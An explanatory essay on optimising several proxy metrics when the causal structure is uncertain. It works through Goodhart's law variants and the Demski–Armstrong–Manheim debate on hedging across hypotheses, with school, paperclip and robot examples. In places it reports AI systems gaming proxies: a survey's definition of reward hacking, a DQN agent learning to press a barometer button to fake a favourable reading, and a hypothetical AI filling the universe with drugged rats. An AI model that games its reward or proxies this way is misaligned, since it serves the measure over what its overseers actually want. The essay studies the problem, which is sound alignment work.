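# Optimising several proxy metrics when the causal structure is uncertain

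## Causal graphs, proxies and the forms of Goodhart's law

Many organisations and computer systems pursue a goal they cannot measure by using something they can. A school wants its pupils to understand mathematics, but it records marks. We call the goal V and the measurable quantities that stand in for it proxies, M1, M2 and so on. Since one proxy can mislead, an agent (whoever or whatever chooses the action) will often watch several, and it may have to act without knowing how its actions, the proxies and the goal affect one another. An appealing policy is to favour actions that raise all the proxies together. In 2019, in the comments under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that uncertainty does not by itself push towards serving every hypothesis. David Manheim, who has written on metrics in public policy, replied that uncertainty about causal structure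 might.

*A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems* (2019) gives a standard formal version of the problem. An agent has a set of available actions, a set of outcomes and a preference ordering over the outcomes. A causal model, which the agent does not know, connects the actions to a target variable that encodes the consequence the agent cares about. The model stays fixed whatever the agent does. An agent that relies on proxies also cannot observe the target variable when it acts.

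### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. An arrow from X to Y means that X affects Y directly, by some route that passes through no other variable in the diagram. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), interventions help to give the arrows their meaning. If there is an arrow from X to Y, then changing X from outside changes Y for at least one set of fixed values of the other variables.

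A strict intervention sets the value of a variable, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, it removes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it, so its effects travel only downstream. A soft intervention adds a new influence on the variable and keeps all the existing arrows. For example, an experimenter who gives parolees regular cash payments changes their income, but their savings, training and families continue to affect it as before.

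The encyclopedia gives a numerical example of a real correlation that is no guide to action. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2. She eats a banana with probability 0.9 if she has the deficiency and 0.1 if she doesn't, and her chance of a migraine is also 0.9 with the deficiency and 0.1 without it. Bananas do not cause migraines, but they are evidence of the deficiency, so an observer should put the chance of a migraine at about 0.65 after seeing her eat one and about 0.12 after seeing her go without. If Cheryl treats her choice of breakfast as an intervention, her decision cuts the arrow from deficiency to banana, and the chance of a migraine is 0.26 whether or not she eats one.

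### A school with two marks

Let V be a pupil's understanding, and let the school record an exam mark and a homework mark:

M1 = V + g1

M2 = V + g2

Here g1 is what coaching in exam technique adds to the exam mark, and g2 is what lenient marking adds to the homework mark. The graph has arrows from V to both marks, from g1 to the exam mark and from g2 to the homework mark. No arrow runs from either mark to V. Better teaching raises V and therefore both marks, whereas coaching raises g1 and therefore only the exam mark. An action like coaching, which raises a proxy without raising the goal, is a direct manipulation.

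Suppose that understanding varies across pupils with a standard deviation of 10 points and g1 with a standard deviation of 5, both normally distributed and independent of each other. Then a pupil whose exam mark is 10 points above average has, on average, 8 points more understanding than the average pupil, since 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. Now suppose the school gives every pupil enough extra coaching to add 10 points to the exam mark. M1 rises by 10 and V does not change. The correlation between marks and understanding also stays the same, because every mark has risen by the same amount, so a head teacher who checked only the correlation would not notice a problem. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that optimisation stops being useful once improvements in the proxy no longer match improvements in the target, and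 a correlation between the two does not show whether they will match.

There is a rival graph in which homework causes understanding:

M2 → V → M1

On this graph M2 stands for the homework itself, with the mark as an honest record of it. Practice builds understanding, and understanding then shows in the exam. Consider a homework club that gets every pupil to hand in complete work. If the rival graph is right, the club raises the homework mark, then understanding, then the exam mark. If the first graph is right, the club enters at the same place as lenient marking, and only the homework mark goes up. (Even a proxy that does cause the goal gives no guarantee, since an action can raise it and still lower the goal, an outcome known as the surrogate paradox.)

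More data may not settle which graph is correct. Provided that coaching and lenient marking vary independently, the two graphs agree on which variables are correlated. In both, the two marks are correlated across the whole school but not among pupils with equal understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this pattern as one that fits three graphs equally well, the fork from the middle variable and the chain in either direction. So a third candidate also fits, in which preparing for the exam builds understanding and understanding then improves the homework. Knowing which variable comes first in time can distinguish the graphs, and so can certain assumptions about the shape of the noise or of the effects. But the results showing this assume that the data include every variable in the graph, and the school does not record V.

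### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, when discussing British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that this slogan covers four different failures, which differ in how the relation between proxy and goal breaks.

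The regressional form arises because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. A college that admits the applicants with the highest exam marks will get able pupils who were also, on average, lucky on the day. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the simplest and most fundamental of the effects, since no inexact measure can avoid it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that it is Goodhart's law at all. This objection has some merit, because in the simple model, where the proxy is the goal plus independent normal noise, a higher mark still predicts more understanding however strict the college becomes, though less than someone who took the marks at face value would expect.

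In the extremal form, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, an anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relation between measured speed and wind damage changes at the top of the scale.

The causal form occurs when someone acts to raise the proxy and the action breaks the proxy's link to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

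The adversarial form requires a second party with its own aims. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras for the money.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the forms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (Fronsdal, 2024) drops the adversarial form from the list of mechanisms, on the ground that an adversary works by exploiting one of the others. That seems right for the causal graph. For example, a teacher who inflates homework marks to collect a bonus and a head teacher who inflates them sincerely believing it will help pupils learn both push on g2.

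Uncertainty about the graph bears most directly on the causal form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting from intervening. A college that admits applicants by exam mark is selecting, because its choice leaves each applicant's understanding and mark unchanged. A college that tries to raise the marks of pupils it has already admitted is intervening, and the effect depends on where in the graph it intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three possible points of intervention.

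- *A shared cause.* Some variable X affects both the goal and the metric, and the regulator (their word for whoever acts on the metric) sets X as high as it will go. Goal and metric may both improve. But differences in X were what made them vary together, and once X is the same everywhere, only the separate errors remain. Their example is a pair of correlated tests: a teacher who trains general test-taking skill will probably find the two scores less correlated afterwards. The outcome need not be worse than before, though further pushing on the metric may achieve less.
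- *An intermediary.* The goal affects X, which affects the metric, and the regulator sets X. In the school, understanding shows itself in written answers and the answers earn the mark, so a teacher who has pupils memorise model answers takes hold of the middle of the chain. The mark can rise while understanding stays put, and the two become independent.
- *The metric itself.* The regulator sets the metric and touches nothing else, as when a teacher simply changes the grades. It makes no difference here how the goal and the metric were connected.

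On their account, none of this requires a false belief. They give the example of a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many windmills that they slow the wind and make the model inaccurate.

### Wrong about structure, strength or chance

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, holds by contrast that every Goodhart problem stems from misunderstanding the relations between intervention, target and measure. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two typologies count different things. Manheim and Garrabrant count a Goodhart effect whenever optimisation makes the statistical relation collapse. Mateusz counts a failure only when the result disappoints the agent and the agent then sees that it should have intervened differently. A teacher who changes grades destroys their correlation with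 learning, but has misread the causal graph only if the aim was to improve learning rather than to have fun. In the windmill example, Mateusz would say that the planner's model left out the arrow from windmills to wind.

The narrower definition is more useful for choosing among actions, and it separates errors into finer categories. An agent can be wrong about the structure of the graph, meaning which variables it contains and which arrows join them. Medical researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques help to cause Alzheimer's disease and aimed drugs at them, though the plaques may be only a symptom. An agent can also have the arrows right but be wrong about the function, meaning how strongly and in what direction one variable affects another. Doctors advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, but avoiding exposure turned out to make allergies more likely. Finally, an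 agent can misjudge the randomness, for instance by assuming that severe accidents are much rarer than they are and preparing too little for them.

In the school example, whether homework builds understanding or merely reflects it is a question of structure. If it does build understanding, how much a fourth hour adds to the third is a question of function. How far luck moves an exam mark is a question of randomness. Mistakes about some of these do more harm than others. Noise that only adds to the outcome, as Mateusz points out, changes what the agent should expect but not how its actions rank, whereas an arrow missing from the causal graph can put the wrong action at the top. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi ask in *On the strength of goodhart's law* whether learning on a causal structure without being aware of it can pull a proxy away from the intended goal, and they answer that it does.

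Being wrong about the causal structure also differs from being unsure of it. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a survey of methods that use causal graphs to choose the next experiment, reserves the term "graph misspecification" for a learner that relies on a single incorrect graph. A learner with graph uncertainty keeps several candidate graphs, perhaps with a probability on each. The agent with several proxies is in this second position. Because it is aware of its uncertainty, we can ask whether that uncertainty should change its behaviour.

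### Joint improvement and joint maximisation

"Raise all the proxies" can mean joint improvement or joint maximisation. Joint improvement is a change that raises every proxy. An agent that uses it as a rule rejects any action that fails to raise them all, and chooses among the rest on other grounds. Joint maximisation is a search for the action with the highest combined score, such as the sum of the proxies or the lowest of them. Suppose the first graph is correct and the school can choose among three policies, with the following effects in points.

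| Policy | Change in V | Change in M1 | Change in M2 | Sum of M1 and M2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | +4 | +4 | +4 | 8 | 4 |
| Exam coaching | 0 | +15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Coaching with lenient marking | 0 | +15 | +12 | 27 | 12 |

If only the first two policies are available, the filter rejects coaching and keeps teaching. A maximiser's choice depends on how it combines the scores. Maximising the sum selects coaching, while maximising the lower of the two marks selects teaching. Once the third policy is available, the filter accepts both it and teaching, and the head teacher may still choose teaching because it costs less or because she distrusts the alternative. Either maximiser must choose the third policy, which does not improve understanding.

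The effect of optimising proxies depends on how hard they are pushed as well as on the rule. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of language model training, reports that a high proxy score goes with genuine quality early in training. It defines reward hacking as the stage at which optimisation shifts the model towards outputs that raise the score but degrade the true objective. A modest joint improvement in the proxies may therefore stop before this stage, while maximising them jointly may reach it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers the expected goal among cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold m, as m approaches the proxy's upper limit. There is no Goodhart effect if the expected goal rises to its maximum and the proxy stays informative. The effect is weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong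 if it falls to its minimum. These definitions concern selection by a single proxy pushed to its extreme, so they do not predict the effect of a small intervention on two proxies.

Manheim and Garrabrant also work with a single metric, and say in a footnote that using several follows similar dynamics. With two marks, however, the head teacher can see whether a policy moved both or only one. She does not know whether homework builds understanding or reflects it, and she cannot always tell where a new policy will enter the graph. Does that uncertainty give her a reason to insist that a policy raise both marks? If so, does it also give her a reason to look for the policy that raises them most?

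## Does uncertainty alone favour actions that serve every hypothesis?

The head teacher could treat her two marks as two hypotheses about what matters, either whatever the exam measures or whatever homework measures. She can put a probability on each and ask which policy does best on average. In the standard approach from decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent unsure which utility function is correct can weight each one by its probability, add them up and choose the action with the highest total, which is the action's expected utility. A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in.

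### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in April 2019 that an AI system could escape Goodhart's law if it accounted properly for its uncertainty about the goal. In his example, a robot must cross a grid to reach a flag. If its designers penalise it only for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but smashes some vases, which people also value. Armstrong suggests that the robot treat the baby as one example of what people value. From other examples it learns that people value roughly one object in six, at about a tenth of the value of a baby, and it plans its route accordingly.

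The robot can also allow for its designers' overconfidence. Suppose they first estimate that they value one object in twelve, then raise this to one in nine and one in six as the damage mounts. With hindsight, they would say one in three. A robot that has noticed they keep underestimating can adopt one in three without waiting for further revisions.

This robot, however, knows something about the direction of its error. Unknown objects may be valuable, and it has no reason to think that crushing them would be good. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* describes an agent without that knowledge. The agent's goal is V = M + W, where M is the proxy and W is the error. If the agent considers every possible error as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel on average, so the expected value of V is M for every action. The agent then maximises the proxy as though it had no doubts.

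Armstrong gets a different result by also assuming that maximising the proxy serves the goal worse than some default policy would. In his example, a factory's goal is to make nails and its proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent would produce huge numbers of pieces that are useless as nails. If the error had the opposite sign, the goal would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. Ruling out such goals breaks the symmetry, so the agent no longer just maximises the proxy. But this may not help much. One commenter objected that the new assumption counts only against the policy the agent was about to follow, so the agent can switch to another policy with a very high proxy score and the same flaw.

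### Averaging imperfect functions

Demski had claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* He begins with what he calls a loose intuition that if it is dangerous to optimise hard for a utility function that is only roughly right, then optimising hard for an average of several such functions should be dangerous too, because the average is also only roughly right. The average may be closer to the truth than any of its parts, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski regards that as a difference of degree.

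A recent formal result suggests that the degree of optimisation matters a great deal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises the expected value of a proxy reward. If the agent is capable enough, it causes a catastrophe and does worse than if it had ignored the proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. However few bits are available, some proxy still improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Averaging over hypotheses could add information to the proxy, but by this result it would have to add an enormous amount to make unlimited optimisation safe.

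Maximising an average gives the agent some incentive to hedge, since a terrible score under one hypothesis lowers the average. Demski thinks this incentive is fairly weak. The probability of a hypothesis determines the rate at which the agent trades its score against the others' scores, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. For example, suppose that the true utility function has probability 0.4 and two false ones have probability 0.3 each, with all three scored from 0 to 1. An action that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on both of the others has an expected utility of 0.6, while an action that scores 0.55 on all three has an expected utility of 0.55. The agent chooses the first and achieves nothing of value, even though it considers the true function more likely than either rival.

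Demski concludes that the true function is guaranteed some consideration only if its weight is above 1/2. If the weight is w and some action scores 1 on the true function, that action has an expected utility of at least w. Any action that scores 0 on the true function has an expected utility of at most 1 − w, so it cannot be chosen if w is above 1/2. More generally, the chosen action must score at least 2 − 1/w on the true function. This minimum is 0.75 when w is 0.8, 0.33 when w is 0.6, and 0 when w is 0.5.

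Demski acknowledges that this is a worst case. Hypotheses that the agent finds plausible will usually overlap, because they have to fit the same evidence about what people want. In the school, both hypotheses favour better teaching. He worries that the hypotheses will overlap most on familiar plans, whereas an agent that optimises hard will search among unfamiliar ones. There it may find a plan that scores extremely well on several hypotheses and very badly on one.

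One commenter replied that the agent would notice the disagreement and ask people for clarification before acting. This would help in many cases. But Demski answered that there is a limit to what the agent should give up to get information, and that no available evidence may be able to separate the last few hypotheses. The agent must then choose while still uncertain.

### Paperclips and staples

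In his exchange with Manheim, Demski considers an agent that assigns 50% probability to a utility function that counts paperclips and 50% to one that counts staples. The agent could make an object that works as both, which he calls a "stapleclip". But a stapleclip might take so much more material that the agent would do better to make only paperclips or only staples and accept the risk of being wrong.

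Some arithmetic shows exactly when this happens. Suppose the agent has R units of material, a paperclip or a staple uses one unit, and a combined object uses v units. Let p be the probability that paperclips are what matters. If the agent gambles, it puts everything into the likelier object:

expected utility of gambling = max(p, 1 − p) × R

If it makes combined objects, it gets the same score whichever hypothesis is true:

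utility of combined objects = R / v

Making one object that serves both hypotheses is the better choice only if v, the material it uses, is below 1 / max(p, 1 − p). That limit is 2 units when p is 0.5 and 1.25 units when p is 0.8. Even at p = 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, an agent whose combined object needs 3 units should not make any. Splitting the material equally between paperclips and staples in that case gives R/2 on average, the same as making only one of the two.

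Now suppose utility is the square root of the number of objects, so each extra paperclip or staple is worth less than the one before. With p = 0.5 and v = 3, the expected utilities are as follows.

| Policy | Utility equal to the number | Utility equal to its square root |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on one object | 0.50 R | 0.50 √R |
| Split the material equally | 0.50 R | 0.71 √R |
| Make combined objects | 0.33 R | 0.58 √R |

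Splitting is now clearly the best of the three and gambling is the worst. The probabilities, the material and the objects are the same in both columns, so the agent's uncertainty cannot explain the difference, and the hedging comes from the shape of the utility function.

Even here the agent does not make combined objects, because a combined object takes 3 units, while a separate paperclip and staple take 2 in total. At even odds, a combined object is worthwhile only if it takes less than 2 units, whether utility is the number of objects or its square root. The square root gives the agent a reason to make both paperclips and staples, but whether it is best to make both with a single action depends on the available options.

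The hedge also shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. With square-root utility and p at 0.8, the best split puts 94% of the material into paperclips and 6% into staples. That split has an expected utility of 0.82 √R, against 0.80 √R for making paperclips alone.

If the numbers of staples and paperclips are the proxies, a rule that demands joint improvement requires only that both increase. An agent that wants to gamble on paperclips can satisfy the rule by making one staple and using the rest of the material for paperclips. When the agent can mix actions this finely, the rule barely restricts it and provides almost no hedge. The rule is more restrictive when the agent must choose between whole policies, as the head teacher does.

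### The same odds with different options

Armstrong argued later in 2019 that ignoring one hypothesis can be right. In his example, a robot starts on the middle of three squares. Under one hypothesis it earns a point for every turn it spends on the left square, and under the other it earns a point for every turn on the right. It gives the left hypothesis a probability of 50.1% and the right 49.9%, and it cannot learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which earns an expected 0.501 points a turn. Going back and forth would serve both hypotheses equally, but the robot would spend half its turns in the middle and average only a quarter of a point a turn under either one.

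Armstrong defends letting a difference of 0.2 percentage points make the right square irrelevant. He argues that even someone who cared only about that square would have agreed to the policy in advance, provided that they thought the two hypotheses equally likely to come out ahead, and would object only after learning that they had lost. The policy gives them an even chance of a full point a turn, which is better than a guaranteed quarter of a point.

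He then changes the squares but keeps the probabilities the same. If the robot can reach an extra square that earns 0.7 under the left hypothesis and 0.5 under the right, the expected score there is 0.60, so the robot should go there, which serves both hypotheses. If the extra square instead earns 1.5 under the left hypothesis and −0.1 under the right, its expected score is 0.70. The robot should go there too, although it does harm if the right hypothesis is true.

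With diminishing returns, the robot should instead keep going back to both squares for ever, however unequal the probabilities are, as long as neither is zero. This assumes that each turn on a square earns slightly less than the last, and that the robot gives somewhat less weight to later turns.

Armstrong replied that Demski's point about a weight of 1/2 applies only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. He thinks human values are fragile, meaning that losing any one of several key things, such as friendship or fun, would be a great loss that no amount of the others could make up for. Each key thing then has diminishing returns. Its first units are worth a lot, so even a hypothesis with a low weight can justify providing some. In the staples example, with square-root utility, the 6% of material that goes to staples achieves 24% of the highest possible staple score.

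Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives a larger example. An agent has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables. It knows that people care about five of them and 100 of the others, but it does not know which 100. Returns diminish, so 200 units raise a variable to about 14. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level. How the agent invests depends on what it maximises.

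- *The mean of the five known variables.* The agent invests 200 units in each and nothing in the rest.
- *The expected mean of all 105 variables that people care about.* The agent still favours the known five, invests a little in the ordinary unknown variables and leaves the stiff ones close to zero.
- *The expected value of the lowest of the 105.* The agent raises the known variables and the ordinary unknown ones to the same level. If there are 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about at least one of them is about 99%, so the agent has to raise those as well.

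In the last two cases the agent is equally unsure which variables matter. It protects the stiff ones only when, under its utility function, one neglected variable can spoil the whole outcome. This supports both Armstrong's claim that expected utility can produce caution and Demski's claim that uncertainty alone cannot. Armstrong acknowledges that the example is limited to variables that people want to be high, if they care about them at all. If the agent didn't know whether people wanted a variable high or low, it would not know which way to hedge.

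Demski agreed that a further assumption was needed, but he was reluctant to make one about resources. He thought it more promising to ask how much hypotheses learned from the same data must agree, because agreement would make it hard to satisfy some while entirely failing others. He added that this did not seem quite enough.

### Four ways to combine hypotheses

An agent can also change how it combines its hypotheses. Suppose it has 100 units of material, no combined object is available, and the probability that paperclips matter is 0.8. Let c be the number of paperclips and s the number of staples. The agent could maximise any of these:

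- Weighted sum: 0.8c + 0.2s
- Weighted product: c^0.8 × s^0.2
- Smooth minimum: −(1/k) ln(0.8e^(−kc) + 0.2e^(−ks))
- Minimum: the lower of c and s

The smooth minimum is a compromise between the weighted sum and the minimum, and k sets how close it comes to the minimum. This is a common version. With k at 0.04, the four rules lead to the following choices.

| Rule | Paperclips | Staples | Expected score | Score if the worse-served hypothesis is true |
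|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Weighted product | 80 | 20 | 68 | 20 |
| Smooth minimum | 67 | 33 | 60 | 33 |
| Minimum | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Maximising the weighted sum gives the highest average score if the probabilities are correct and the hypotheses use comparable scales, but it doesn't guarantee anything for a hypothesis with a weight of 1/2 or less. The scales can matter as much as the probabilities. If the second hypothesis counted staples in milligrams, its numbers would be so large that the agent would make only staples. Armstrong recommends rescaling the utility functions before adding them, although he says each standard method introduces some distortion.

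Demski mentioned the weighted product in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* to show that an agent need not be willing to sacrifice a hypothesis altogether. If an action scores zero under any hypothesis, its product is zero, so the agent avoids that action whenever it can. In this example, the agent divides the material in proportion to the probabilities. Changing the units from staples to milligrams doesn't affect its choice, because the change multiplies every product by the same amount. But the rule needs a meaningful zero point and cannot handle negative scores, so it excludes hypotheses under which some outcomes are worse than nothing. The protection can also be slight, since a hypothesis with probability 0.001 would get a thousandth of the material.

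Maximising the minimum gives the best possible result under whichever hypothesis does worst. The choice does not depend on the probabilities, so the agent would make 50 staples even if the chance that staples matter were one in a million. Of the four methods, this one also favours combined objects the most. If a combined object used 1.5 units, an agent following the minimum would make about 67 of them, while an agent following the weighted sum would still make 100 paperclips.

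The smooth minimum depends partly on probability and gives more protection than the sum, but someone has to choose k. In this example, the agent goes back to making only paperclips if k is below about 0.014.

Two of these alternatives give the same choices as maximising expected utility with curved utility functions. Maximising the weighted product is equivalent to maximising 0.8 ln(c) + 0.2 ln(s), which is expected utility with a logarithmic curve. The smooth minimum gives the same choices as expected utility with an exponential curve. In both cases the agent hedges because the rule bends the utility functions, as the square root did.

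Armstrong makes a more general version of this argument in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He says that if we have a good reason to use a minimum, we can build that reason into the utility functions and average them as before. If we fear that averaging will lead to some particular disaster, we can ask how bad the disaster would be and how much we would give up to avoid it. Maximising the minimum skips this comparison. For example, if a variable that might be essential has already fallen below an acceptable level, an agent that maximises the minimum would give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of restoring it.

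His argument is persuasive where the designers know the trade-offs, but he admits that he has not fully proved it and that there may be a practical case for the minimum. That cruder rule could turn out safer if people are too clever in trying to write down all their preferences. One commenter raised a further difficulty, using the example of a vehicle crossing a minefield. If an opponent has placed the mines where they will do the most damage, the driver has to reason about the worst arrangement, and the calculation starts to resemble taking the minimum. The driver can still use probabilities once she has worked out the opponent's best strategy, but she gets those probabilities by considering the worst case.

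### When the true goal is not on the list

So far we have assumed that the agent's hypotheses include the true one. This assumption is known as realizability, and Demski thinks Bayesian agents rely on it too heavily. Maximising expected utility would be the right policy if the agent's probabilities were objectively correct, or if they captured somebody's precise subjective uncertainty. But the agent is a small part of a much more complicated world, and its designers can only hope that the probabilities they give it are good enough.

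When an agent's hypotheses don't include the true one, more evidence may not correct its errors. Its beliefs may never settle, and its estimates may stay consistently too high or too low. Demski gives the example of an agent whose options with estimated values above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner corrects such systematic errors, so it would lower its estimates for these options and choose something else. A Bayesian agent is guaranteed to become calibrated only if its hypotheses include the true one (realizability).

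Armstrong accepts that his proposal needs realizability and tries to secure it by definition. He specifies a process that constructs a utility function from facts about a person, and defines the output as the person's true preferences. The correct answer must therefore be among the possible outputs. Demski was not convinced, partly because he doubts that humans have a utility function. Armstrong's method guarantees that the agent's list contains whatever the process produces, but it doesn't guarantee that the process produces what we care about.

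One commenter suggested a weaker condition. The true utility function need not be on the list, as long as every action it would rule out is also ruled out by some function on the list. This is a better argument for demanding joint improvement than a general appeal to uncertainty. A head teacher may have no mark that measures understanding, but she can still avoid harmful policies if each one lowers at least one of her marks. But the condition helps only if a single bad score can block an action. Under a weighted sum, good scores elsewhere can outweigh it. Some harms may also not show up in any of the marks. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) that agents that try to do well on a whole set of proxies can still neglect things that matter if nobody can measure them.

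A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, examined the dispute in 2023. Their *AISC team report* separates the agent's ideal beliefs, which would make full use of its information, from the estimated beliefs it can compute. With ideal beliefs, the agent replaces each proxy score with the expected value of the goal given that score. If high scores tend to be overestimates, the expectation already accounts for this, so on average the chosen action does no worse than the agent expected. In this sense, Bayesian reasoning does overcome Goodhart's law. With estimated beliefs, the agent maximises an approximation to the correct expectation. The approximation is itself a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too.

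The team illustrates this with a simulation that contains two kinds of action. The proxy tracks the true value closely for safe actions but barely tracks it for unsafe ones. An agent with ideal beliefs can tell the two apart and avoid the unsafe actions. When the agent has to rely on estimated beliefs, the unsafe actions bring back the Goodhart effect. The agent could form further beliefs about how reliable its estimates are, but it would have to estimate those too. The team doubts that these further beliefs help, because the first estimate should already have used everything the agent knew.

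These results suggest responding to uncertainty by optimising less instead. One way to do this is quantilization, in which the agent starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by estimated utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. Demski likes that a quantilizing agent can safely optimise harder as it becomes more certain of the goal. The agent does not try to satisfy every hypothesis, and the protection comes mainly from staying close to actions whose effects people already know.

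Demski limited his claim about uncertainty to cases "without further assumptions". In the paperclip case, the two counts are connected only by the material they compete for, whereas Manheim replied that proxies with a common causal link to the goal may rise together when the agent acts on the right cause.

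## When the goal causes the proxies

Demski left the causal form of Goodhart's law out of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* because he thought it would raise large questions in decision theory that were beside his main point. In the comments, Manheim defended Armstrong's approach for this form. He accepted that the approach cannot fix the regressional and extremal forms by itself, and he set aside cases with an opponent. He argued that a single agent that may be wrong about what causes what is safer with several metrics than with one. Acting on the true cause of the goal should raise all of them, while acting on one metric does not raise the others.

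In the school's first graph, understanding causes both marks and neither mark causes understanding. A simple experiment shows how an agent given only one mark to optimise can go badly wrong.

### A dog and a barometer

Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart’s Law and Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a dog in Scotland that wants to go for a walk. The weather on the walk depends on the air pressure beforehand. High pressure brings sun nine times in ten, and low pressure brings rain nine times in ten. The dog cannot observe the pressure, but a barometer in the house reads it correctly nine times in ten. The barometer also has a button that sets the reading to high, whatever the pressure is.

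At each step the dog can wait, press the button, go out in a coat or go out without one. Going out without a coat earns 8 points in sun and loses 8 in rain. Going out in a coat earns 4 points in rain and loses 8 in sun. The dog loses 1 point for each step it spends indoors. Pressing the button is a direct manipulation, since the pressure causes the reading and the reading has no effect on the weather. In the first experiment the pressure is equally likely to be high or low at every step, so the dog's best strategy is to wait for a high reading and then go out without a coat.

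Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, ten times each. A2C learned to wait in all ten runs and averaged 4.15 points. DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs and averaged 2.05 points.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82%, so leaving without a coat is worth 5.12 points on average. A dog that waits for such a reading spends an average of one step indoors, which loses it 1 point and leaves 4.12. A dog that presses the button also earns 5.12 in the half of cases where the reading is already high. In the other half, it loses 1 point by changing the reading and then goes out with an even chance of rain, for an average of −1. Overall, it earns about 2.06.

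Ashton's tentative explanation is that DQN learns from batches of stored experiences, which include the reading but not the action that came before it. DQN therefore mixes the high rewards that follow genuine readings with the poor ones that follow pressing the button. A2C learns only from experience gathered under its current policy, which seems to protect it, though Ashton was surprised that it did so well. He accepts that recording past actions might fix the problem here, but says that hidden causes in real applications may act over such long periods that a longer record would not help.

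A second experiment gave the dog something like a second proxy. Ashton made the pressure tend to persist from one step to the next, so the current weather also gave information about it. The button does not affect the weather. DQN still pressed the button in all ten runs and averaged only 0.87 points, but in two of those runs it learned to stop pressing and go out only when the barometer and the weather both indicated sun, which Ashton describes as an improvement. A2C made better use of the weather, waiting a step when the barometer read low but the sky was clear, and averaged 3.58 points. This is slight evidence for Manheim's idea, because the second indicator helped when the agent used it, but it also shows that an agent can mostly ignore a second indicator that is available to it.

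The failure is not limited to the example of the barometer with a button. Majka and colleagues distinguish three causal structures in which a learner that ignores causes can go wrong. In the familiar one, a confounding factor affects both the proxy and the goal. They call the second "mirror confounding", and they adapt the third, a cascade, from earlier work. In all three, the learner has a single proxy.

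In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim doubts that agents can generally work out the causal graph before they act. He argues that inferring causes takes a lot of computation and data, and that even randomised trials do not settle the structure unless they test every combination of factors. He also expects tests to miss the problem, because their designers usually choose the available actions with the causes already in mind. If he is right, agents will often have to act while several graphs are still possible.

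### Manheim's argument and its premises

Manheim made his case in a short comment and did not set out its premises. It needs at least these four:

- The goal, or something that causes the goal, also causes all the proxies.
- The proxies do not cause one another, so tampering with one leaves the others unchanged.
- The agent can act on the goal or its cause, at a cost that compares well with the alternatives.
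- No cheap action raises all the proxies while bypassing the goal.

Manheim nearly states the last premise. He says using several metrics helps if a significant part of the combined metric has a causal connection that nobody can game.

His example concerns a very powerful AI system whose designers mistake endorphins in the brain for the whole of what humans want. The system might fill the universe with rats on happy drugs. If the designers instead give endorphins a weight of 50%, the other 50% could go to a measure that requires a different way of producing happiness or life satisfaction. Manheim argues that the system would then prefer whatever scores well on the second measure, rather than give half the universe to the rats. That option will also involve a fair amount of endorphins, and it only has to produce anywhere close to as much as the rats do.

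How many more endorphins drugged rats can produce per unit of resources before the system chooses them over satisfied lives depends on the weights. Suppose a unit of resources spent on satisfied lives adds 1 point to each measure, and the same unit spent on drugged rats adds r points to the endorphin measure and none to the other. With equal weights, the rats score r/2 and the satisfied lives score 1, so the system chooses the satisfied lives if r is below 2. If endorphins have weight w, the limit is 1/w. The same holds if endorphins have a 50% chance of being the whole score, because the rats' expected score is still r/2. This agrees with Manheim's remark that if weighting can fix a causal mistake, randomisation probably can too.

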